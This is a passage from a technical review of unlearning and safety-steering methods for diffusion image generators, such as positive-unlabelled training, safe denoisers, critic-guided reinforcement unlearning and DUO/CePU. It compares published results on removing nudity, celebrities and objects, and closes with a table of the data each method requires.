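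VDU divides the forget set out of a distribution over the model's weights. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, instead subtract unsafe images from an unlabelled mixture. Their paper appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. With $\ell(x)$ for the noise-prediction error on image $x$, the identity gives

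$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\ell].$$

The left side is what a provider would like to minimise, and the right side requires no images labelled safe. This subtraction needs only a sample of the unsafe images and an estimate of $\pi$, whereas Alberti and colleagues' subtraction needs the complete forget set.

Minimising this difference trains the model on safe images only. To push it away from unsafe ones as well, Takahashi and colleagues treat $e^{-\ell(x)}$ as the probability that an image is safe, so that a low error means "probably safe". A standard classification loss then penalises each known unsafe image by $-\log(1-e^{-\ell})$. The complete loss is

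$$L = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[-\log(1-e^{-\ell})\big] + \max\!\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\ell]\Big).$$

The first term acts like gradient ascent with a weight of $1/(e^{\ell}-1)$ on each image, where $\ell$ is the model's error on that image. The weight is about 20 when the error is 0.05, 0.6 when it is 1, and 0.05 when it is 3. As in NPO, the weight shrinks as the model forgets, but here it depends on the error itself rather than on how far the error has risen above a reference model's.

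The maximum in the second term guards against a negative difference. The difference estimates an error on safe images, so it should never be negative. But with only a few unsafe examples, the model can make it negative by doing very badly on those particular images. When that happens, training reverses until the difference is positive again.

Takahashi and colleagues tested this by splitting ordinary datasets in two and calling one half unsafe. For CelebA, they mixed 2,000 portraits of the wanted sex with 200 of the unwanted sex, and labelled another 200 of the unwanted sex as unsafe. They split CIFAR-10 into vehicles and animals and used ten times as many images in each group. They set $\pi$ to 0.1, close to its true value of 0.091. The table shows the results of fine-tuning existing models. Each cell gives the percentage of generated images that a classifier placed in the wanted half, followed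 by the FID against real images of that half.

| Wanted images | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture | Whole mixture treated as safe | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 31.8 / 84.1 | 74.1 / 26.7 | 76.3 / 24.5 | 85.8 / 19.0 |
| Animals | 68.1 / 35.1 | 87.6 / 20.3 | 89.2 / 19.5 | 95.4 / 19.4 |
| Men | 24.9 / 100.3 | 86.6 / 43.8 | 86.8 / 43.5 | 97.3 / 46.9 |
| Women | 75.1 / 43.7 | 90.5 / 30.5 | 90.7 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 39.1 |

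Ordinary fine-tuning already helped a lot because the mixture had ten wanted images for every unwanted one, a higher ratio than in the original models' output. A provider that uses its own model's output as the mixture wouldn't get this benefit, since the proportion of unsafe images would be the same as what the model already produces.

The subtraction then removed much of what was left. When men were the wanted half, it cut the share of women from 13.4 to 2.7 per cent. Treating the whole mixture as safe while pushing away from the labelled images barely helped with the portraits. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to unsafe images in the mixture, which weaken the push. Their own method gives the push only a tenth as much weight as that version does, so its improvement probably comes from the subtraction.

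They conclude that their method doesn't compromise image quality, which is too generous. The FID rose from 30.5 to 39.1 for portraits of women, although removing the men should have lowered it. For models trained from scratch on STL-10, another dataset of animals and vehicles, it rose from 136 to 150 when animals were the wanted half. But on CIFAR-10 vehicles, the method had the best FID of any method tested.

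Overestimating $\pi$ did less harm than the beach example suggests. For CIFAR-10 vehicles, both measures were best with $\pi$ between 0.15 and 0.20, about twice the true value. For animals, a $\pi$ of 0.2 removed the most vehicles, but the FID was best at or below the true value. A larger $\pi$ also strengthens the push away from the unsafe images, which may explain the better removal. Vehicles and animals share little except backgrounds, so an overestimate removes little that should be kept. It could remove much more when the unsafe images show nude people and the safe ones show clothed people, because the two share nearly everything.

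A small test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, closer to a real use, aimed to generate middle-aged men without ever producing Brad Pitt. The mixture had 64 images of middle-aged men and 16 of Pitt, and the labelled set had another 20 of Pitt. After ordinary fine-tuning, 80 per cent of the generated men were not Pitt, the same share as in the mixture. Using the subtraction with the true $\pi$ of 0.2 raised this to 99 per cent.

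This evidence is weaker than it looks. Takahashi and colleagues give no figure for the original model, which may rarely have drawn Pitt when asked for a middle-aged man, so the fine-tuning may have created the problem that the subtraction then avoided. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for their own method than for the others, so it may have learned less from the mixture. The test also doesn't show what the model draws when someone asks for Pitt by name.

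They acknowledge that the method depends on representative examples. If odd digits are unsafe and the labelled set contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model will still generate 9s. They suggest that a few photographs may be enough for one person's face, while a varied category needs many more.

They also mention that a provider could add a small number of images known to be safe, though they don't test it. One way would be to average two estimates of the error on safe images. The subtraction gives one, and the known safe images give another directly:

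$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known safe}}[\ell] + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\ell]}{1-\pi}$$

The direct estimate doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it would limit the damage from a bad guess of $\pi$. The provider with 200 reported images could easily add 50 pictures of clothed people, which wouldn't have to match any of the reported images.

### Subtracting the average unsafe image during generation

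The same subtraction can steer a model while it generates a picture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use the fact that a noise prediction implies an estimate of the clean image. For a noisy picture $x_t$, the ideal estimate $D_{\text{all}}$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind it, weighted by their probability. If $\rho$ is the probability that the clean image is unsafe, this average is also a mixture, and rearranging it gives

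$$D_{\text{safe}} = D_{\text{all}} + w\,(D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad w = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$ and a pixel's average brightness is 0.6 over all candidates and 0.8 over the unsafe ones, then $w = 1$ and the safe average is 0.4. At the start of generation, the picture is pure noise and carries no information about whether the final image will be unsafe, so $\rho$ equals $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.1$, the weight is 0.11. If the picture starts to turn into a nude and $\rho$ reaches 0.9, the weight rises to 9.

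The model itself supplies $D_{\text{all}}$. For $D_{\text{unsafe}}$, Kim and colleagues average the unsafe images they have, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the noisy picture, much as ReTrack weights neighbouring images. Computing $w$ is harder, because it requires comparing the noisy picture with every safe image in the training data, and Stable Diffusion learned from billions. They keep only the unsafe half of the comparison:

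$$w \approx \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(x_t\,|\,x_n),$$

where $q(x_t\,|\,x_n)$ is the probability density of getting the noisy picture by adding noise to unsafe image $x_n$, and $\eta$ is a constant that they tune.

This shortcut ignores resemblance to safe pictures, which the exact subtraction takes into account. A half-finished picture of a clothed woman on a beach may resemble several reported nudes, but it also resembles many safe pictures, so its exact weight would be small. Its approximate weight could be larger because it depends only on the resemblance to the nudes.

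For text-to-image generation, the correction applies only during roughly the noisiest fifth of the steps and only when the weight exceeds a threshold. In later steps, a blend of many unsafe pictures would act as visible noise. The correction adds about 0.02 seconds to the three or four seconds each image takes.

The table shows how often three sets of adversarial prompts still produced nudity, along with the FID on everyday captions. The safe denoiser rows combine that method with SLD or SAFREE. The last row comes from *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which uses the same tests and baselines. Its method, DSC, adjusts the guidance at each step based on how much the direction for removing nudity overlaps with the direction for following the prompt.

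| Method | Ring-A-Bell (%) | UnlearnDiff (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 42.2 | 62.8 | 27.38 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 |
| SLD with safe denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.59 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 |
| SAFREE with safe denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 22.55 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 |

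The safe denoiser helped SLD most on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid the explicit words that text-based methods rely on. On its own, it reduced nudity on those prompts from 96 to 63 per cent. It also works on newer models, cutting successful Ring-A-Bell attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 from 30 to 20 per cent. DSC's much lower figures suggest that deciding when and how strongly to intervene matters at least as much as having unsafe images.

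The provider will probably get somewhat weaker results from its 200 images than Kim and colleagues got from 515. When they tested sets of between 200 and 500 images, larger sets worked better. They generated their images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept those that NudeNet scored above 0.6 for nudity. They used the same detector and threshold to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so their reference images fit the test unusually well.

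A test on an ImageNet model that takes class labels shows the weakness of the approximate weight. The unsafe images were photographs of Chihuahuas. The share of requested Chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68 per cent to zero, but the share for the other 999 classes also fell, from 76 to 14 per cent. A model that loses four-fifths of its recognisable pictures to avoid one breed of dog isn't much use. Kim and colleagues emphasise that Sparse Repellency, a similar method that pushes pictures out of a fixed radius around each unsafe image, did worse, at 1 per cent. Kim and colleagues' correction ran over a wider range of steps here than in the nudity tests, which may have made the damage worse.

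The method also works poorly when the unwanted class is common. In a portrait model whose output was 64 per cent women, using 1,000 portraits of women as the unsafe images lowered that share only to 56 per cent. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts the idea to text, notes that the approach assumes far more safe data than unsafe data. The exact formula holds without that assumption, but the approximations may depend on it.

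Safe denoisers can remove content that the prompt doesn't mention. When asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion imitates Munch's *The Scream*. With a safe denoiser that used four versions of the painting as the unsafe images, it drew Barbie without Munch's style. A word-based method would have had no word to remove, though this is only one example.

Safe denoisers don't change the model's weights, so they do not unlearn anything in the strict sense. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes guidance during generation. Leaving the weights unchanged may not matter much to a provider that runs the model on its own servers, and the provider can add a newly reported image to the unsafe examples without any training. It is decisive for a released model, because users can leave out the correction as easily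 as a negative prompt.

The provider also has to keep the unsafe images for as long as the service runs, which is awkward if someone asked the company to delete photographs of their face. A provider could avoid both problems by training the model to reproduce the corrected predictions, as ESD does with negative guidance. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, and the trained model would inherit the errors in those predictions.

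### Letting a detector sort the model's own images

A provider with a good detector can use it to sort the model's output into safe and unsafe images, instead of estimating the safe part by subtraction. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures from prompts, a detector scores them, and training makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. The method changes the weights, so the protection remains when someone downloads the model.

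For nudity, the reward $r$ is 1 minus the detector's probability that the finished picture is unsafe. The difficulty is that a picture takes 50 steps and gets only one score, so training can't tell which steps deserve the credit. Vysotskyi and colleagues add a critic, a second network that looks at the unfinished picture and predicts its final score, $V$. Training then follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t,c)\,\big[r(x_0) - V(x_t,c,t)\big].$$

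If the critic predicts 0.3 at some step and the finished picture scores 0.9, that step becomes more likely. If the critic had predicted 0.9, the step's probability wouldn't change. Subtracting the prediction makes the gradient less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the prediction depends only on the picture before the step.

Vysotskyi and colleagues removed 20 kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier did not detect the removed object in 95.4 per cent of images and still recognised the other objects in 81.6 per cent. Recognition of the other objects ranged from 65 per cent after removing fish to 96 per cent after removing rabbits. The corresponding overall figures were 92.2 and 55.8 per cent for ESD, and 86.9 and 96.4 per cent for SalUn, which uses retained images.

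NudeNet found 40 exposed body parts in the model's images from a standard set of risky prompts, compared with 123 for ESD and 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A different detector supplied the reward during training, so the model had not just learned to exploit errors in the detector it was trained on. An attack that rewrites prompts brought nudity back in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for ESD and 2 per cent for EraseDiff.

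The method uses no safe counterparts and no retain set, but its detectors learned from both safe and unsafe examples. The object detector is a classifier that Vysotskyi and colleagues trained on all 20 kinds of object, so pictures of the other 19 served as safe examples. The nudity detector is a public model that separates unsafe images from normal ones. Someone had to collect and label those normal images, even if the provider never sees them. The training prompts for nudity also come from captions of a dataset that includes a "neutral" category.

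Other reinforcement methods use the same kind of information. The reward in *ForceForget* (2026) combines a classifier's scores for "Neutral" and "Porn". *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) notes that such methods often require training a reward model to tell safe images from unsafe ones, and proposes a way to avoid that training.

A detector also gives less guidance than a matched pair about what to keep. If someone asks for a woman on a beach, the detector gives a clothed woman and an empty beach the same top score. Vysotskyi and colleagues observe that removed objects are usually replaced by something plausible, such as another object or a person, rather than by noise. But they include no term for preserving other content, and they warn that the model may learn to fool the detector. After removing nudity, they measured prompt-following only by CLIP score (30.3, compared with 31.3 for Stable Diffusion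 1.4) and did not separately test images of clothed people.

For nudity, the provider could use an existing detector, and training would take two to five hours on one high-end graphics card. For a private face, it would first have to build a detector, perhaps by positive-unlabelled learning from its images of that face and last month's unsorted output.

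## What comparisons show about the value of paired safe images

Most published comparisons test one complete method against another. DUO and ESD, for instance, differ in their training data, losses and the parts of the network they change. To find out what the safe images contribute, researchers would have to vary only those images.

### A fair test

Such a test could take one generator and the provider's 200 unsafe images, and train with DUO's loss and pure-noise term in four versions:

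- with no safe images, which turns the loss into NPO plus the pure-noise term
- with 200 pictures of clothed people that the same generator drew from unrelated prompts
- with DUO's edited counterparts, shuffled so that each unsafe image has the wrong partner
- with DUO's matched pairs

If the unrelated pictures worked much better than no safe images, the model would evidently need examples of what to keep. The shuffled counterparts also match the unsafe set's mix of content, such as its share of forests and kitchens, because editing preserves it. If they worked better still, that mix would matter too. To show that the matching itself helps, matched pairs would have to work better than shuffled ones.

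The versions would forget at different speeds, so a single training length would favour one of them. Researchers could train each version at several strengths and compare how much each preserved at the same level of forgetting. They would need to test pictures of clothed people as well as everyday captions, and use many prompts. With 95 prompts per version and success rates around 90 per cent, a gap of up to about 9 percentage points could be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts per version, that gap falls to about 3 points.

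The comparison would take a modest amount of computing time. Patel and colleagues unlearn a few-step generator in about 15 minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, running four versions at five strengths, with three random seeds each, would take about 15 hours, plus the time to generate test images.

Park and colleagues never ran DUO without its safe images. The caption-only version of PAIR comes closer to that test, but its captions came in safe and unsafe versions, so it still had safe examples as text.

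Better pairs did little to help PAIR preserve the original pictures. Kim and colleagues replaced their image editor with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Nudity fell slightly, to 2.3 per cent, and similarity to the original pictures stayed at about 75 on the 100-point SSIM scale. Similarity was also about 75 with a tenth as many pairs.

A safe example can be too close to the unsafe one. *EraseFlow* (2025) compares several anchor prompts. Prompts close to the unwanted concept, such as "a shirtless man", removed it poorly, while neutral and opposite prompts removed much more of it without harming image quality. This comparison tested prompts rather than images, but an edited image that leaves someone half undressed might have the same weakness.

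### Why few-step generators need another error measure

The most extensive comparison of paired methods concerns few-step generators. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. DUO's noise-prediction error is a poor guide for some of these models because they blend the noisy input into their output:

$$f_\theta(x_t,t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t,t),$$

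where $F_\theta$ is the reconstruction implied by the predicted noise. Suppose $c_{\text{skip}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.8$ at some step. Even with a perfect noise prediction, a fifth of the output would still be the noisy input.

Patel and colleagues show an example in which using the error in $f_\theta$ itself, the obvious remedy, also unlearned poorly, so the blending can't be the whole problem. They suggest that few-step models depend on consistency, meaning that predictions of the clean image from neighbouring noise levels agree, and that neither error preserves this agreement.

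Their method, CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning), measures the disagreement directly. It adds the same noise to an image at two levels 20 steps apart and computes

$$C_\theta(x) = \|f_\theta(x_t,t) - f_\theta(x_{t-20},t-20)\|^2.$$

The loss has the same form as DUO's preference term, with $C_\theta(x) - C_{\text{ref}}(x)$ in place of the change in noise error. Training makes neighbouring predictions agree more for safe images and less for unsafe ones.

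This disagreement is related to the reconstruction error. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the predictions at neighbouring levels $j$ and $j-1$. Added up from the clean image to noise level $t$, these differences give the whole error:

$$\|f_\theta(x_t,t)-x_0\|^2 = \Big\|\sum_j\delta_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j\|\delta_j\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}\delta_j\cdot\delta_k$$

CePU keeps the first sum, which training can estimate from one pair of levels at a time, and drops the second. This can change which model is rated better. If the reference model's differences are 0 and 1 and the new model's are 1 and −1, the new model reconstructs the image perfectly because its differences cancel. But its sum of squares is 2, against 1 for the reference model, so it would score worse under CePU. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to justify dropping the second sum.

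CePU also has a broader preservation term than DUO, so a comparison between the two changes two things at once.

### Results on few-step generators

Patel and colleagues removed nudity from SD-Turbo and DreamShaper V8, both few-step models based on Stable Diffusion, and tested each with six sets of risky or adversarial prompts. Each cell in the table gives the percentage fall in exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, followed by the LPIPS distance between images generated from harmless prompts before and after unlearning. FADE is a method designed to spare closely related concepts. DPO is DUO without the pure-noise term.

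| Method | Training examples | SD-Turbo | DreamShaper V8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | None | 39.2 / 0.077 | 70.5 / 0.192 |
| ESD-all | None | 67.6 / 0.089 | 92.8 / 0.287 |
| ESD-u | None | 96.2 / 0.479 | 79.2 / 0.274 |
| ESD-x | None | 22.0 / 0.054 | 69.8 / 0.184 |
| FADE | Not paired | 83.2 / 0.110 | 98.2 / 0.413 |
| DPO, $\beta=100$ | Pairs | 93.2 / 0.157 | 91.7 / 0.077 |
| AlignGuard, $\beta=100$ | Pairs | 98.2 / 0.137 | 93.0 / 0.101 |
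| DUO, $\beta=100$ | Pairs | 88.8 / 0.084 | 90.4 / 0.054 |
| DUO, $\beta=250$ | Pairs | 39.5 / 0.024 | 27.2 / 0.016 |
| CePU, $\beta=500$ | Pairs | 99.3 / 0.079 | 95.8 / 0.083 |

On SD-Turbo, DUO at $\beta=100$ removed much more nudity than UCE or ESD-all for a similar change to harmless pictures. At $\beta=250$, DUO removed as much nudity as UCE with less than a third of the change to harmless pictures. CePU did best, cutting nudity detections from 876 to 6.

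DUO probably collapses at $\beta=250$ because the model has trained less. Patel and colleagues divide the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raise $\beta$, and always train for 500 steps. Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so a larger $\beta$ does little to lengthen the steps, while the lower learning rate shortens them. Still, CePU removed 99 per cent at a fifth of the learning rate DUO used at $\beta=100$, so its loss does seem to suit these models better.

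Another way to protect a few-step model is to unlearn first and distil afterwards. Patel and colleagues tried this with DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Detections on one prompt set fell from 291 to 21 after unlearning and were at 20 after distillation. Running CePU on an already distilled model left 19 detections and took 15 minutes instead of an extra day of distillation on four graphics cards.

### Images and pairs at the same time

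DUO's advantage over ESD doesn't show that pairs help, because DUO learns from paired images while ESD learns from a word, so the methods differ in more than pairing. A method that used the same unsafe images with unmatched safe ones might have done just as well. The results also depend heavily on which layers are trained. The three versions of ESD train different parts of the network, and on SD-Turbo they removed between 22 and 96 per cent of the nudity, a far wider range than the gap between DUO and ESD-all.

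All the paired methods in the table used the same training pairs, so the large differences among them reflect their losses and regularisation. When Patel and colleagues removed Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper V8, the rate at which a classifier recognised four other celebrities fell from 68 per cent to 9 with DPO, 26 with DUO, 33 with AlignGuard and 55 with CePU. It also fell to 26 per cent with UCE, which uses no images.

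The safe images may have contributed to this damage, because they show an anonymous woman in Jolie's place. In the toy model, three numbers can represent whether a picture shows Jolie, a famous face and a woman. Subtracting the safe image $(0,0,1)$ from the unsafe image $(1,1,1)$ leaves $(1,1,0)$, so training penalises famous faces as well as Jolie's. Safe images of another celebrity might work better, though the paper doesn't test this.

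The object experiments, which use no safe counterparts, come closer to the missing run. Patel and colleagues describe dropping the safe half of the loss for the older preference methods as well as for CePU. Without it, DPO becomes NPO, and DUO becomes NPO with the pure-noise term. The table compares LPIPS distances from these experiments with those from the paired experiments, both on DreamShaper V8.

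| Content removed | Safe images | LPIPS without pure-noise term (DPO) | LPIPS with pure-noise term (DUO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Matched | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| Angelina Jolie | Matched | 0.100 | 0.035 |
| Brad Pitt | Matched | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| Ten objects, on average | None | 0.331 | 0.063 |

Without safe images or the pure-noise term, other pictures changed drastically. Adding the term reduced the change to nearly the level seen in the nudity run with paired images. Recognition of the other objects was 61.7 per cent with the term and 52.0 without it, compared with 62.2 originally. If this holds for nudity, random noise could serve much of the purpose that DUO's design assigns to the safe images.

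That condition is doubtful because the rows differ in more than their safe images. The test prompts differed for each kind of content, $\beta$ was higher for the faces, and there was no paired run for objects. The paper's description is brief, and it is not entirely clear whether DPO and DUO were trained on pictures of the other objects. Forgetting was also incomplete. After DUO, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 55 per cent of images, and it recognised churches in 32 per cent, up from 18 per cent before.

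Objects are also an easier case than nudity, because the test checks whether a model that has unlearned golf balls can still generate churches, and the two rarely appear in the same picture. A test comparable to keeping the woman while removing her nudity would check whether the model can still generate the grass under a golf ball, but nobody measured this.

### Learning from bad answers alone

Language models offer a more direct test of adding good examples to bad ones. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make models give answers people prefer by having them unlearn answers people reject. They first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of good and bad answers, then made it unlearn most of the bad ones.

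When the researchers unlearned 150 random groups of 32 bad answers, unlearning some of them made the model worse. These were mostly groups in which a smaller share of the words scored badly. This resembles the problem with unsafe images, since a bad answer can be mostly acceptable text.

Their method, U2A (Unlearning to Align), therefore gives each bad answer its own weight. Let $J$ be the average reward of the model's answers and $\ell$ the log-likelihood of one bad answer. Unlearning that answer with a small weight $\omega$ changes the reward by roughly

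$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla\ell.$$

The change is positive if the adjustments that make the answer less likely also raise the reward. U2A selects the answers with the largest expected gains, unlearns them and updates the weights.

Feng and colleagues then added good answers in growing proportions. The table shows the average reward (higher is better) on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset. The last column gives the reward for DPO trained on complete pairs.

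| Model and unlearning loss | No good answers | 20% | 40% | 60% | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 1.11 | 1.54 | 2.21 | 2.35 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | −0.25 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent | −2.27 | −1.93 | −1.63 | −1.58 | −2.77 |

Llama started at −5.00, so gradient ascent with U2A gained 6.1 points from bad answers alone and another 1.2 from good answers. Most of the benefit of good answers came from the first 40 per cent of them. DPO did worse than gradient ascent with U2A even when U2A used no good answers, though U2A had 27,351 bad answers and DPO had only 12,227 pairs.

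However, U2A used more than bad answers. Gradient ascent without U2A's weights raised Llama's reward only to −4.76. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing and weighting the answers, which requires a reward signal. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, so the reward signal already contained information about good answers, much as a nudity detector contains information learned from safe pictures.

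Gradient ascent with U2A also did worse than DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers and the closest match to unsafe images. With Llama 2, U2A raised the reward from −20.4 to −16.0, while DPO raised it to −8.1. By one measure, the rate of harmful answers fell from 84 to 11 per cent with U2A and to zero with DPO. With Llama 3.1, the rewards were close (−7.6 with U2A and −7.2 with DPO), but the harmful rate was 16 per cent with U2A and zero with DPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn what to generate as well as what to avoid, and that a stronger model can infer more of this by itself.

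These figures may not carry over to image generators. The language models had just been fine-tuned on the bad answers they went on to unlearn, and recent fine-tuning is probably easier to undo than something a generator learned throughout its original training. The Llama models were also chat versions that could already refuse requests, so suppressing a harmful answer could bring out a refusal, which has no equivalent in Stable Diffusion.

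The good answers weren't counterparts in DUO's sense either. A preferred answer responds to the same question as the rejected one but may differ in every sentence, so adding more of them tests the value of good examples, not of close matching. The reward measures how good the answers are but is a poor measure of what else the model has lost. After gradient ascent with U2A on UltraFeedback, Llama's perplexity, which is lower for fluent text, rose from 3.9 to 9.4.

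### What each method needs

A provider's choice of method often depends less on these comparisons than on what data it has. Panda and colleagues emphasise, for example, that VDU needs only some of the images that the model is meant to unlearn.

The table lists the inputs for the main methods, except the frozen reference model, which most of them use and any provider can make. "Generated" means that the unsafe images normally come from the model itself, and "optional" means that the input can improve the results or that only some versions use it.

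| Method | Unsafe images | Concept name | Safe images | Retain or unlabelled data | Detector | Editor | Extra models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Yes | For editing | Matched | No | To check edits | The generator itself | No |
| CePU | Yes | In prompts | Matched | No | No | The generator itself | No |
| PAIR | Yes | In captions | Matched | No | No | Separate model | Image-prompt add-on |
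| AlignGuard | Generated | Yes | Loosely matched | No | No | No | Language model |
| Edited faces | Yes | No | Matched | Retain set | No | Face editor | No |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Yes | No | No | Optional | No | No | No |
| VDU | Yes | No | No | Optional | No | No | Saved copies of the generator |
| ESD | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Co-Erasing | Generated | Yes | No | No | No | No | Image encoder |
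| EraseDiff | Yes | Optional | No | Retain set | No | No | No |
| ReTrack | Yes | No | No | Retain set | No | No | No |
| Positive-unlabelled training | Yes | No | No | Unlabelled mixture | No | No | No |
| Safe denoiser | Yes | Optional | No | No | No | No | No |
| Critic-guided unlearning | No | In prompts | No | No | Yes | No | Critic network |
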